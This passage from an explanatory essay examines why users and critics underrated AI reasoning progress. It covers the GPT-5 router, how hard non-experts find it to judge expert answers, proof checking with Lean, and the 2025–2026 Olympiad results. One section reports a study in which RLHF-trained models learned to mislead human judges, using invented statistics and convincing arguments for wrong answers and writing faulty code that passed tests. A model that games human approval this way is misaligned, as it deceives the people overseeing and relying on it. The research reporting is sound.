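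When the router broke down on launch day, the fast model probably answered questions meant for the reasoning model, though Altman did not say where the questions went. That would explain why GPT-5 seemed worse than it was, because the two models differed a good deal. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger thezvi reprinted users' reactions from that week. One user rated GPT-5 without thinking at or slightly below GPT-4o, but called GPT-5 Thinking an upgrade from o3. The same user called the router "a total mistake" because it meant choosing Thinking for everything.

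A working router would not have solved the problem for everyone, since OpenAI had warned that full reasoning might take a few days to reach free users. Some of the people who tried GPT-5 on the first day and found it ordinary were therefore probably judging only the fast model. Altman promised to show which model was answering and to make it easier to turn on reasoning manually. Five days after the launch, ChatGPT again had a menu, with Auto, Fast and Thinking options.

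### What Altman's figures show

Altman reported on 10 August 2025 that, with GPT-5, the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025), who reproduced the post, took this to mean that very few people had ever used the old menu to switch away from GPT-4o.

That is right about a typical day, but daily figures don't show how many people had ever used a reasoning model. Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) wrote in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* that over 99 percent of free users had yet to interact with one, which a daily share can't establish. Suppose that 0.5 percent of free users pressed the Reason button each day. If they were always the same people, 99.5 percent never pressed it. If they were a new random selection every day, someone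 who used ChatGPT on 100 days had a 39 percent chance of pressing it at least once (1 − 0.995^100). The truth was presumably somewhere in between, but Altman's post doesn't include enough information to tell where.

The figures count people rather than messages, so a subscriber who sent one hard question and thirty easy ones counts the same as one who used GPT-5 Thinking all day. They come from the first three days after a heavily advertised launch, when many people were trying the new model out of curiosity. They do not separate users whom the router sent to the reasoning model from those who chose it, and they do not measure whether anyone got a better answer.

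Even so, the increase is too large to dismiss. But on a given day, 93 percent of free users and 76 percent of Plus subscribers still did not use a reasoning model. Many of them may have had no question that needed one.

### Why OpenAI removed the router for free users

On 11 December 2025, four months after introducing the router, OpenAI switched it off for free and Go users. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that the change was meant "to maximize choice", although free users could already choose reasoning manually before GPT-5 and mostly hadn't.

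WIRED reported a different reason, according to The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. A person familiar with the matter told the magazine that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. Reasoning models could take minutes to answer a complex question, and some people apparently did not want to wait. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback from free and Go users showed they preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

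Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the decision to cost. Altman's figures make that plausible. If the share of free users using a reasoning model each day rose at least sevenfold, the cost of answering people who paid nothing must have risen too.

The claim about daily use rests on one anonymous source, and OpenAI did not publish the numbers. But the two explanations fit together, because a company would have struggled to justify a feature that cost more and made people come back less often, even if it gave better answers.

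### Price, defaults and impatience

Three things could have kept people from using reasoning models: they cost money, ChatGPT did not select them by default, and they were slow.

Price can't explain much of the low use of reasoning models by the summer of 2025. Free users had been able to press the Reason button for six months, but fewer than 1 percent used a reasoning model on a given day. Plus subscribers are an even clearer case, because they had already paid and had more o4-mini messages than most people would need, yet only 7 percent used a reasoning model on a given day. The weekly cap on o3 may have led some of them to use it sparingly, but it would not have stopped them from using o4-mini.

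Defaults explain more of the low use of reasoning models. To use the old menu well, people had to know that the models differed, remember which of o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o was which, and recognise when a question was hard enough to need the slower one. When the router began choosing the model, use of reasoning models among Plus subscribers more than tripled within days, at the same subscription price. Curiosity about GPT-5 must have caused some of the increase, and higher limits may have helped, but these seem unlikely to account for all of it.

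Some of the best evidence that users were impatient comes from people who had chosen to use a reasoning model. In September 2025, OpenAI gave paying users of GPT-5 Thinking a control for how long the model should think, because some had complained that its answers took too long. The new default for Plus users was shorter than the old one. OpenAI shortened the standard setting again in January 2026, saying it had observed that users preferred faster responses, and made another small cut in February. Users could still select the longer setting. OpenAI does not say how many did, and shorter thinking times also saved it money, so these changes don't clearly show what users wanted. But if people who had deliberately turned on reasoning found it slow, people with simple requests, such as for a recipe, were probably even less patient.

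The usage study described earlier suggests why. Most requests were for writing, practical advice or information, and on many of these a reasoning model's answer would have been only slightly better, often not enough to justify waiting a minute for it. Users who didn't wait may have been making a reasonable judgement rather than being impatient. That would be a problem only if they made the same judgement about questions where the wait was worthwhile.

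### Did DeepSeek's users notice?

DeepSeek-R1 looks like a good test of whether people missed the gains because they lacked access. It was free and widely used, and it was far better than GPT-4o at competition mathematics. If lack of access was the obstacle, many ordinary people should have discovered in early 2025 that AI had become much better at reasoning.

R1's popularity got OpenAI's attention. TechRadar described the release of o3-mini as partly an attempt to win back attention and traffic. But people had many reasons to try R1. It was new and free, and a Chinese company's success against richer American rivals was news. The number of people who tried R1 is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of its reasoning. Nobody seems to have surveyed them about it, and the results would have been hard to interpret because people who had never used another chatbot had nothing to compare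 R1 with.

The router is a somewhat better test, because it gave a reasoning model to ChatGPT users who had not asked for one. If lack of access had been the main reason for their indifference, they should have liked the change. WIRED's source said that daily use fell, which suggests that access alone was not enough to make reasoning models popular. Users may still have noticed that some answers were better but decided that the improvement was not worth the wait.

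R1 is a stronger objection to one version of the access argument, that price excuses journalists and critics who wrote that AI had stopped improving. Those who published that claim after January 2025 could have tried a good reasoning model for free.

### Access in 2026

Users later found it harder to tell whether they were using a fast model or a reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explains that Instant, the default, could switch to Thinking by itself for complex tasks, and that ChatGPT might not show this when the reasoning was brief. By then, asking users would have been an unreliable way to learn whether they used a reasoning model.

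In August 2026, OpenAI announced unlimited text chats for free and Go users, along with the Think button. But the default still depended on the plan, and someone who never pressed Think could easily judge AI by its faster answers alone.

Companies often announced their best models before most users could try them. In 2024, OpenAI published scores for o1 and o3 roughly three to four months before subscribers could use either model. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, only a limited set of organisations had access. Six days later, the release notes listed Astra as an option in ChatGPT's voice mode for some plans. Other models took longer or never came out. Some of the strongest mathematics of late 2026 came from unreleased models that were not available on any subscription, including the $200 plan.

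## Can someone without expertise recognise an expert-level answer?

Access to a reasoning model helps people notice progress only if they can tell that its answers are better. Scores on GPQA, a set of 448 questions written by specialists, give some idea of how hard this is. David Rein and seven colleagues built the test in 2023. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, a page that tracks test scores, experts with PhDs in the right field got 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting identified mistakes. Skilled people from outside the field got 34 percent, although they could search the web and took half an hour or more.

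The outsiders were PhD candidates in other subjects, not ordinary members of the public, as From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* notes. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the same percentages for the Diamond subset, but Steel.dev seems to give them for the full collection. Outsiders probably did worse on Diamond, which has the hardest questions.

With four options per question, someone who knew 12 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 34 percent on average (0.12 + 0.88/4). On the same assumption, an expert's score of 65 percent corresponds to knowing about 53 percent of the answers.

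Suppose one of the outsiders tried to find out whether o1 was better than GPT-4o by answering each question alone and counting how often each model's answer matched. GPT-4o scored 50.6 percent on Diamond and o1 scored 77.3 percent. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, the outsider's answers would match GPT-4o's on about 28 percent of the questions and o1's on about 31 percent. The outsider would need more than a thousand questions, at half an hour each, to be fairly sure that the difference was not luck. An expert's answers would match GPT-4o's on about 39 percent and o1's on about 53 percent, so the expert could be fairly sure after fewer than a hundred questions.

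People who use a chatbot read its explanation and judge whether it is convincing. A good explanation can lead them to an answer they would never have found themselves, but chatbots also give explanations for wrong answers.

### When the wrong answer has a good argument

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after it is trained on human approval. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The judges earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of the model they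 were judging.

The training rewarded outputs that people were likely to approve. For reading, the researchers tried one reward based on people's judgements of such arguments and another on the public's votes between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
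|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely got more answers right, but people approved of their answers more. With the first reward, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The trained model learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students thought of.

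The models were small, and the judges had three minutes with a passage of 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words. Nobody can read that much properly in that time, so the judges had to rely heavily on the model's argument. This weakens the study as a test of what careful readers can do, though plenty of chatbot users don't check sources either.

The result also depends on what the training rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. This is mildly reassuring about reasoning models, because much of their training uses answers that can be checked, but companies also train them on preferences.

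Rewarding only correct answers causes a different problem by making solutions harder for people to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics problems. The solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training.

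The researchers made the solutions readable again by also rewarding those that a much smaller model could check, but the larger model then solved fewer problems. They suggested separating a model's working from the proof shown to the reader. ChatGPT does something similar when it hides the chain of thought and presents a finished answer. This makes the answer easier to read, but it is not evidence that the working was sound.

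### Two proofs of the same fact

Here is a small example of what a judge has to notice. The problem is to prove that if p is a prime number greater than 3, then p² − 1 is a multiple of 24. (For p = 5 it is 24, for p = 7 it is 48, and for p = 11 it is 120.)

**Proof A.** p² − 1 equals (p − 1)(p + 1). Since p is odd, these factors are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8. One of the three consecutive numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it can't be p, so the product is also a multiple of 3. A number that is a multiple of both 8 and 3 is a multiple of 24.

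**Proof B.** p² − 1 equals (p − 1)(p + 1). Since p is odd, both factors are even, so their product is a multiple of 4. One of the three consecutive numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it can't be p. That factor is also even, so the product is a multiple of 6. A number that is a multiple of both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24.

Proof B is wrong because its last sentence assumes that any multiple of both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24, and 12 is a counterexample. The same step is valid in Proof A because 8 and 3 have no common factor, whereas 4 and 6 are both divisible by 2. Everything before the last sentence is true in both proofs, and so is the conclusion, so trying more primes would not expose the mistake.

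Many readers could find this error once they knew there was one. In a research paper, the wrong step may be among hundreds of correct ones, and a specialist may need days to find the equivalent of the number 12.

### How well specialists mark proofs

Even specialists disagree about proofs. In *NaturalProver* (2022), people who judged an early language model's proofs reached a Fleiss kappa of only 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing* (2024) reported finding no earlier study of how accurately people grade proofs to an instructor's specification.

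In a much larger study that followed, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked 5,062 model-written proofs of contest problems over four weeks. All had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They found 43 percent of the proofs correct.

Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of them. Given the share of proofs that were correct, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8. The comparison with 2022 is rough because the earlier judges also rated vaguer qualities such as usefulness. If each judge errs with probability p and the errors are independent, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². Setting this equal to 0.904 gives a p of about 5 percent, or about 250 wrong marks in the whole collection.

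The true error rate may be higher. Most disagreements arose because one judge missed an error, and an error that both missed would not cause a disagreement. The judges also had help that an ordinary user lacks: official solutions where available, the option to abstain, and, for most of the project, a list of possible issues written by o4-mini.

Graders sometimes disagree about the standard a proof must meet. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 25 proofs that three automatic judges had passed and a human grader had failed. Its verdict matched the human grader's on 15 and the automatic judges' on 10. Some of these disagreements were about whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

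Mathematicians get a first impression of an argument from its "smell" before checking each step, according to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026). This works less well on AI-written proofs. People with poor intuition tend to write proofs with superficial faults that alert an expert, whereas AI can write a proof that looks flawless but contains an absurd mistake, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. Readers outside the field depend on appearances even more than specialists do.

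### What blind comparisons measured

In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five prompts and asked people to vote without knowing which model wrote which. In *On GPT-4.5*, thezvi reports that voters preferred GPT-4's answers to four of the five prompts, and that he chose GPT-4's answers to three. According to Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-4.5 got 56, 43 and 35 percent of the votes on the first three questions.

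After GPT-5 launched, a website let people compare it with GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* (2025) reports that a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5, though they may not be typical users. The site's anonymous creator used the version of GPT-5 without reasoning and told both models to give short, unformatted answers so that users could not easily tell the models apart.

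Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of models, found that evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5. The study focused on qualities such as tone and emotional intelligence. It covered 490 evaluators and 850 interactions, according to Plushcap's *Bringing light to the GPT-4o vs. GPT-5 personality controversy*.

None of these comparisons tested whether people could pick the correct answer to a hard question, so they are weak evidence about whether laypeople can recognise better reasoning. They are good evidence that people don't necessarily like a newer model's replies more. Small margins are also normal in such tests. According to a comment reprinted by thezvi, the original GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in only about 70 percent of comparisons.

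### Why a miscounted letter weighs so much

thezvi also notes that GPT-4.5 gave the wrong number of Rs in "strawberry". Anyone can count the letters and know for certain that the model is wrong. When GPT-5 suggested the sum that Aaronson needed for his proof, only someone who knew the subject could tell that it worked.

The results from the reading experiment give a rough idea of how unequal these two kinds of evidence are. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right, and a judge approves every right answer and 65 percent of wrong ones. The judge's approval raises the chance that the answer is right only from 50 to 61 percent (1/1.65), whereas the miscounted letter lowers it to zero.

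A visible mistake influences a layperson's opinion much more than an apparently good proof. But basic mistakes are poor evidence that a language model can't solve hard problems. Klowden and Tao observe that the same AI can routinely make basic errors and still answer a complex problem more accurately than human experts. Judging a person this way would be reasonable, because an adult who couldn't count the letters in a word would be most unlikely to prove a new theorem.

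Laypeople may also overrate the models, because they can't tell a false lemma from a true one and so may be impressed by nonsense. Someone who asks chatbots for new theories of physics may well rate them too high, though someone who mostly tests them with letter-counting puzzles will probably rate them too low.

### Answer keys, panels and Lean

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A person who doesn't know how to factorise 8,051 can still multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. For most hard questions, though, users need an answer key to check the response, and they would seldom need to ask if they already had one.

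A matching answer also doesn't guarantee a sound argument. When Dekoninck and colleagues had judges read solutions with correct final answers, o3 lost almost 30 percent of its score because of faulty proofs, compared with 8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A user who needs only the number may not care about a faulty proof, but anyone who wants to reuse the method should.

Panels of experts can read the whole argument, but their time is scarce. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a 2026 test of AI on research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Specialists refereed all 39 submissions, and each received at least two reports, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). In the third batch, in October 2026, a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank one scored zero. The penalty seems fair, because a wrong proof takes a referee hours to check.

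*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that even very reliable models would still need expert checking. If an AI wrote 100 papers a day and 99 were correct, a mathematician would have to read all 100 to find the flawed one. The essay concludes that any error rate above zero makes such a tool unusable. That goes too far, since mathematicians already use a literature that contains mistakes, although they have experience judging which human authors to trust.

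Reviewers also miss mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), which presents a proof-checking tool called OSVerify, reports that the tool found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed them all. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held. In another manuscript, three AI reviews found nothing wrong with a repaired proof before OSVerify found an error that invalidated it. The tool's makers have a reason to report such successes, but the cases suggest that a second chatbot's approval is not enough to establish that a proof is correct.

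Automatic graders are better at comparing models than at judging whether a particular proof is correct. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), one grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with experts' averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. However, on individual solutions, it sometimes missed high-level logical errors or penalised correct but unconventional proofs. Such mistakes may not show in an average, but they matter to a user, who usually cares about one answer.

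Lean offers much stronger assurance. Anyone with the right software can rerun the check without understanding the proof. According to the Hindustan Times, programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages so that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. These checks let Lean's developers vouch in November 2026 for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that was far too long for anyone to read.

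But a small slip in the formal statement can make a proof worthless. For example, the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, can be written as "for every whole number N, there is a p such that p is greater than N *and* both p and p + 2 are prime". A slightly different version, "for every whole number N, there is a p such that *if* p is greater than N, *then* both p and p + 2 are prime", is trivially true, because p = 0 is never greater than N and so the condition never applies. Lean would accept that proof even though it shows nothing about primes.

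Formal statements sometimes contain errors. *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to check human-written Lean statements and estimated that about 83 percent matched the original problems in one well-known collection and 65 percent in another. A model's estimates are rough, but a human expert who examined a selection of the statements also found errors.

Even after a proof has been formally checked, people still have to check the written paper. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found substantial support for the main results in a collection OpenAI published that year, and no confirmed errors remaining in them. But it warns that formal proofs of those results do not mean that people have reconstructed every argument in the papers. One of the human reviews also needed correcting. Time is another obstacle. Klowden and Tao estimated in March 2026 that turning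 an ordinary proof into a formal one typically takes five to ten times as long as writing the ordinary proof, though AI tools were reducing the work.

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is important either. It would accept a formalised version of Proof A just as it would accept the solution to a famous problem. Mathematicians have to know the field to decide whether a theorem is new or whether anyone needed it, and they often find out only when others start using the result.

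## Why did the 2025 Olympiad gold medals not settle the argument?

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hardly anyone disputed the proofs, but people argued about the conditions under which the models had produced them and about how much a school contest shows.

### Two scores of 35

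Both models scored 35 out of 42, the lowest score that earned gold, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth. Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* reports that 67 of the 630 contestants won gold and that five of them had perfect scores.

DeepMind and OpenAI had their proofs marked differently. Luong and Lockhart (2025) say in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they use for students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and called most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark each proof independently and then agree on a score.

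One IMO coordinator doubted that any company's answers were marked in the same way as the students'. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking for marks on the spot. Students get their marks only after coordinators have consulted a confidential marking scheme and one another.

That matters most for partial solutions, where graders must decide how many points to deduct for a gap. A complete proof is easier to judge, and both companies published their proofs. A reader on the same page checked the answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected all of them to get full marks, although OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 was roundabout.

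In Problem 1, for example, n lines together pass through every dot of a triangular grid with n dots along each side, where n is at least 3. The models had to prove how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The answer is 0, 1 or 3. The edge of the triangle has 3(n − 1) dots, and a line that does not run along a side passes through at most two of them. If n is greater than 3, then 2n is less than 3(n − 1), so at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line and its dots leaves a smaller triangle with one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, where a few cases remain. According to the readers, OpenAI's model took the approach they would expect from most people, while Google's found a less obvious lemma that ruled out two sunny lines.

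### How the systems worked

DeepMind's 2024 entry, which combined AlphaProof with a geometry system called AlphaGeometry 2, solved four problems and scored 28 points. Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, notes that this was the highest silver score that year, one point short of gold. The change from silver to gold therefore amounts to one more solved problem, on a different year's exam.

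The systems' methods had changed more. In 2024, experts translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean and translated the proofs back, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025, Gemini Deep Think read the official problems, wrote its proofs in English and finished within the contest's time limit. It explored several possible solutions in parallel and could combine them before answering. DeepMind had trained it further with reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and had given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips on approaching Olympiad problems.

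OpenAI disclosed less. Its researcher Alexander Wei said the model worked under the same time limit, without tools or the internet. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the company described it as a general-purpose reasoning model with no specific training on IMO tasks. The model also explored many lines of reasoning at once. Wei's colleague Noam Brown said this took a lot of computing but did not give the cost.

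Sequoia Capital's podcast summary, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, says the team's reinforcement learning methods could handle tasks whose results are hard to verify. This may be more important than the medal, because earlier large gains had come mostly in subjects with checkable answers, and a method that also worked for proofs might work for other kinds of writing. But OpenAI did not publish the method, so outsiders could not test the claim.

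### The same problems on public models

MathArena, the project behind the USA Olympiad test described earlier, tested publicly available models on the 2025 IMO problems. The Decoder reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 13 points, but a bronze medal required 19. Marcus adds that o3, o4-mini, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all averaged 7 or less. Someone who tried the problems that week with an ordinary subscription would have seen mostly failures.

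Within days, however, Huang and Yang published proofs of the first five problems they had obtained from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had the model draft a proof, then repeatedly check it for errors and revise it. They also gave it hints, suggesting induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. These are standard methods that a solver might try anyway, but choosing the right method is part of solving a problem.

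The difference between 13 points and five solved problems suggests that the public model could already find many of the right ideas, and that much of what it lacked was a reliable way to notice and fix its mistakes. The difference does not measure the pipeline's effect, because of the hints and because different people judged the proofs.

### When OpenAI announced its score

OpenAI published its result on Saturday 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony. According to The Express Tribune, the IMO had asked the companies working with it to wait until 28 July. OpenAI was not one of those companies. Brown said he had told one organiser about the announcement beforehand, and that the organiser asked only that OpenAI wait until the ceremony was over, which it did.

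A coordinator disputed this, saying the post came before the closing ceremony and calling OpenAI's conduct "rude and inappropriate". Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025) reports both accounts. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* puts the post right after the ceremony, before the party. In *IMO 2025*, the grader sragavan99 (2025) says an AI company announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals, which could have been during the ceremony or just after it. On all these accounts, the students had very little time to enjoy their results before the news was about AI.

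DeepMind then brought its own announcement forward to Monday 21 July. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had respected the organisers' original request. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports that Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's entry, pointed out that nobody had marked OpenAI's proofs by the official guidelines. Those guidelines are confidential, though, so OpenAI could have used them only by working with the IMO.

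The timing made the result look like a publicity contest between two companies, which probably encouraged people to distrust it, even though the timing does not affect whether the proofs are correct.

### Can anyone compare a model with a student?

Terence Tao argued on Mastodon that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with human contestants unless the testers fix the conditions in advance. He imagined a team leader who gives students days instead of hours, lets them work together and hands in only their best solution. A team that would normally miss bronze might then win gold. Tao did not accuse either company of doing this, but he said he would not comment on self-reported results whose methods had not been disclosed beforehand.

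Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* makes a similar comparison for the common practice of generating several solutions and submitting the best, called best-of-n. To see how much this can change a score, suppose a contestant's attempts are independent and each earns either full marks or nothing. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of six succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁶.

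| Problem | One attempt | At least one success in six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 30% | 88% |
| 4 | 70% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 98% |
| 6 | 2% | 11% |
| **Average score** | **about 20 points** | **about 35 points** |

The same contestant moves from just above the 2025 bronze threshold to about the gold threshold without learning any mathematics, but only if somebody always picks the correct solution. If the choice among the six is random, the average stays at 20. If a person makes the choice, some of the credit belongs to that person, but a model that chooses for itself is using its own ability to recognise a sound proof.

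A time limit does not settle the argument either, because a hundred copies of a model running side by side for four and a half hours do 450 hours of work. Dolinar said that the IMO could not validate the methods, the amount of computing used, whether people had been involved, or whether the results could be reproduced. This also applied to DeepMind, since the IMO had checked its answers but not the system that produced them.

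Selection can also happen between companies, because a company that did badly in private could say nothing. Students can't withhold their results in this way. As the coordinator at the closing party observed, a student's mark on a problem is published even if it is zero.

Some of this was foreseeable. In a June online chat for Lean users (Myers and Buzzard, 2025), Myers wrote that a proper comparison would need the same marking schemes as for students, and that AI developers should already have been talking to the organisers. Buzzard replied that he had emailed them himself.

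Tao's critics accused him of changing his standard, because a month earlier he had talked about a future contest in which AI systems would face the same problems as people, with the same time limit and judges. That proposal is consistent with his objection, since the organisers would set the rules beforehand.

A better reply is that a correct proof remains correct however many attempts came before it. People who want to know whether machines can solve such problems at all need only read the proofs. Tao's argument still weakens claims that a model is better than most gold medallists, or that OpenAI's model is as good as Google's. It also matters to anyone paying for the computing, since a proof that takes thousands of attempts may be too expensive to be useful.

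### How people received the result

Some forecasters had been far too pessimistic. Wei wrote in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that in 2021 he had predicted AI would score 30 percent on MATH, a much easier test, by July 2025. He had also thought everyone else was too optimistic. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave a 5 percent chance that a language model would either find a qualitatively creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. Both companies' models solved Problem 3.

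Even so, the same newsletter concluded in August that the contest had revealed little. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. Problem 3 was unusually easy that year, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes solved it.

That argument is good on the hardest problem a model can solve but less persuasive on reliability. A model that sometimes solves each of five problems would seldom solve all five in one exam, and the best public model averaged 13 points. Completing five proofs within the time limit was an improvement, even if earlier systems could have produced each proof individually.

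Mathematicians were impressed but mostly saw the medals as evidence of contest skill. According to Willison (2025), Daniel Litt called a gold-medal tool "obviously immensely impressive" but said in the same post that it did not mean mathematics was solved. Marcus cites Buzzard's warning that success on IMO problems might not lead to progress in research. He adds that many top contestants became competent but not outstanding mathematicians, and that some outstanding mathematicians never did well in contests. New Scientist (2025) reported that experts wanted formal proofs and more detail about the systems.

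Marcus was partly persuaded. He accepted that the two experimental systems were much stronger than the public models MathArena had tested. But former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted world-class AI mathematicians within a year, and Marcus called that "pure fantasy". An OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture the following May, which makes Marcus's dismissal look too confident, though one result is not enough to show that the model is a world-class mathematician.

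General news outlets reported the same score in opposite ways. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold-level scores* opened by saying that humans had triumphed, because five students had earned perfect scores and beaten both models. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* joked that the models had "defeated some high schoolers in math." Neither article would have told readers much about how quickly the models were improving.

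Most people could not try the medal-winning models. OpenAI said it would not release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months, so the GPT-5 that disappointed many users in August was a different model. A DeepMind researcher told Axios (*Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025) that the company's entry was very close to the main Gemini model already on offer. That probably understated the difference a user would notice, since the entry had extra training and special instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13 points. DeepMind planned to give a version to mathematicians and other testers first, and then to subscribers on its most expensive plan.

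### The 2026 Olympiad

In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores on the Olympiad. Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 each earned 42 points, as did seven of the 666 student contestants, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The gold threshold that year was 29.

The conditions addressed some of Tao's objections. Companies received the problems only after the students finished, had to submit solutions within a set time and could not intervene. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) says Xiaohongshu described the rule against intervening as forbidding hints, edits and any human choice among several solutions. The companies still did not disclose how much computing they used or how many attempts their systems made.

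Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported perfect scores for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI. The IMO did not mark their proofs. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that Das ran the tests himself and that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the proofs, including those from Anthropic's model. His four scores are therefore weaker evidence than the two that human coordinators reportedly checked.

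According to Jurnalul, only Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's scores came from the official process. But the news reports of that process rely largely on the companies' statements. None of these three outlets quotes an IMO official confirming the scores, whereas Dolinar confirmed DeepMind's in 2025.

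## How did overclaiming and late disclosure affect belief in the results?

Three episodes gave people good reason to distrust OpenAI's announcements about reasoning models. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath late, the o3 that OpenAI released scored far below the one it had announced, and OpenAI staff claimed new solutions to problems that others had already solved. The quarrel over when OpenAI announced its Olympiad score was a weaker reason for distrust, because it was mostly about manners.

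### Who paid for FrontierMath

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the test. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems and signed agreements to keep them secret. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2 percent of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Epoch then added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark".

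The footnote didn't mention that OpenAI had the problems and many of the solutions. This became widely known in January, after a post on the forum LessWrong claimed that the contributors still didn't know about OpenAI's involvement and that most had expected only Epoch to use their work. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* summarises the post and the replies from Epoch's staff.

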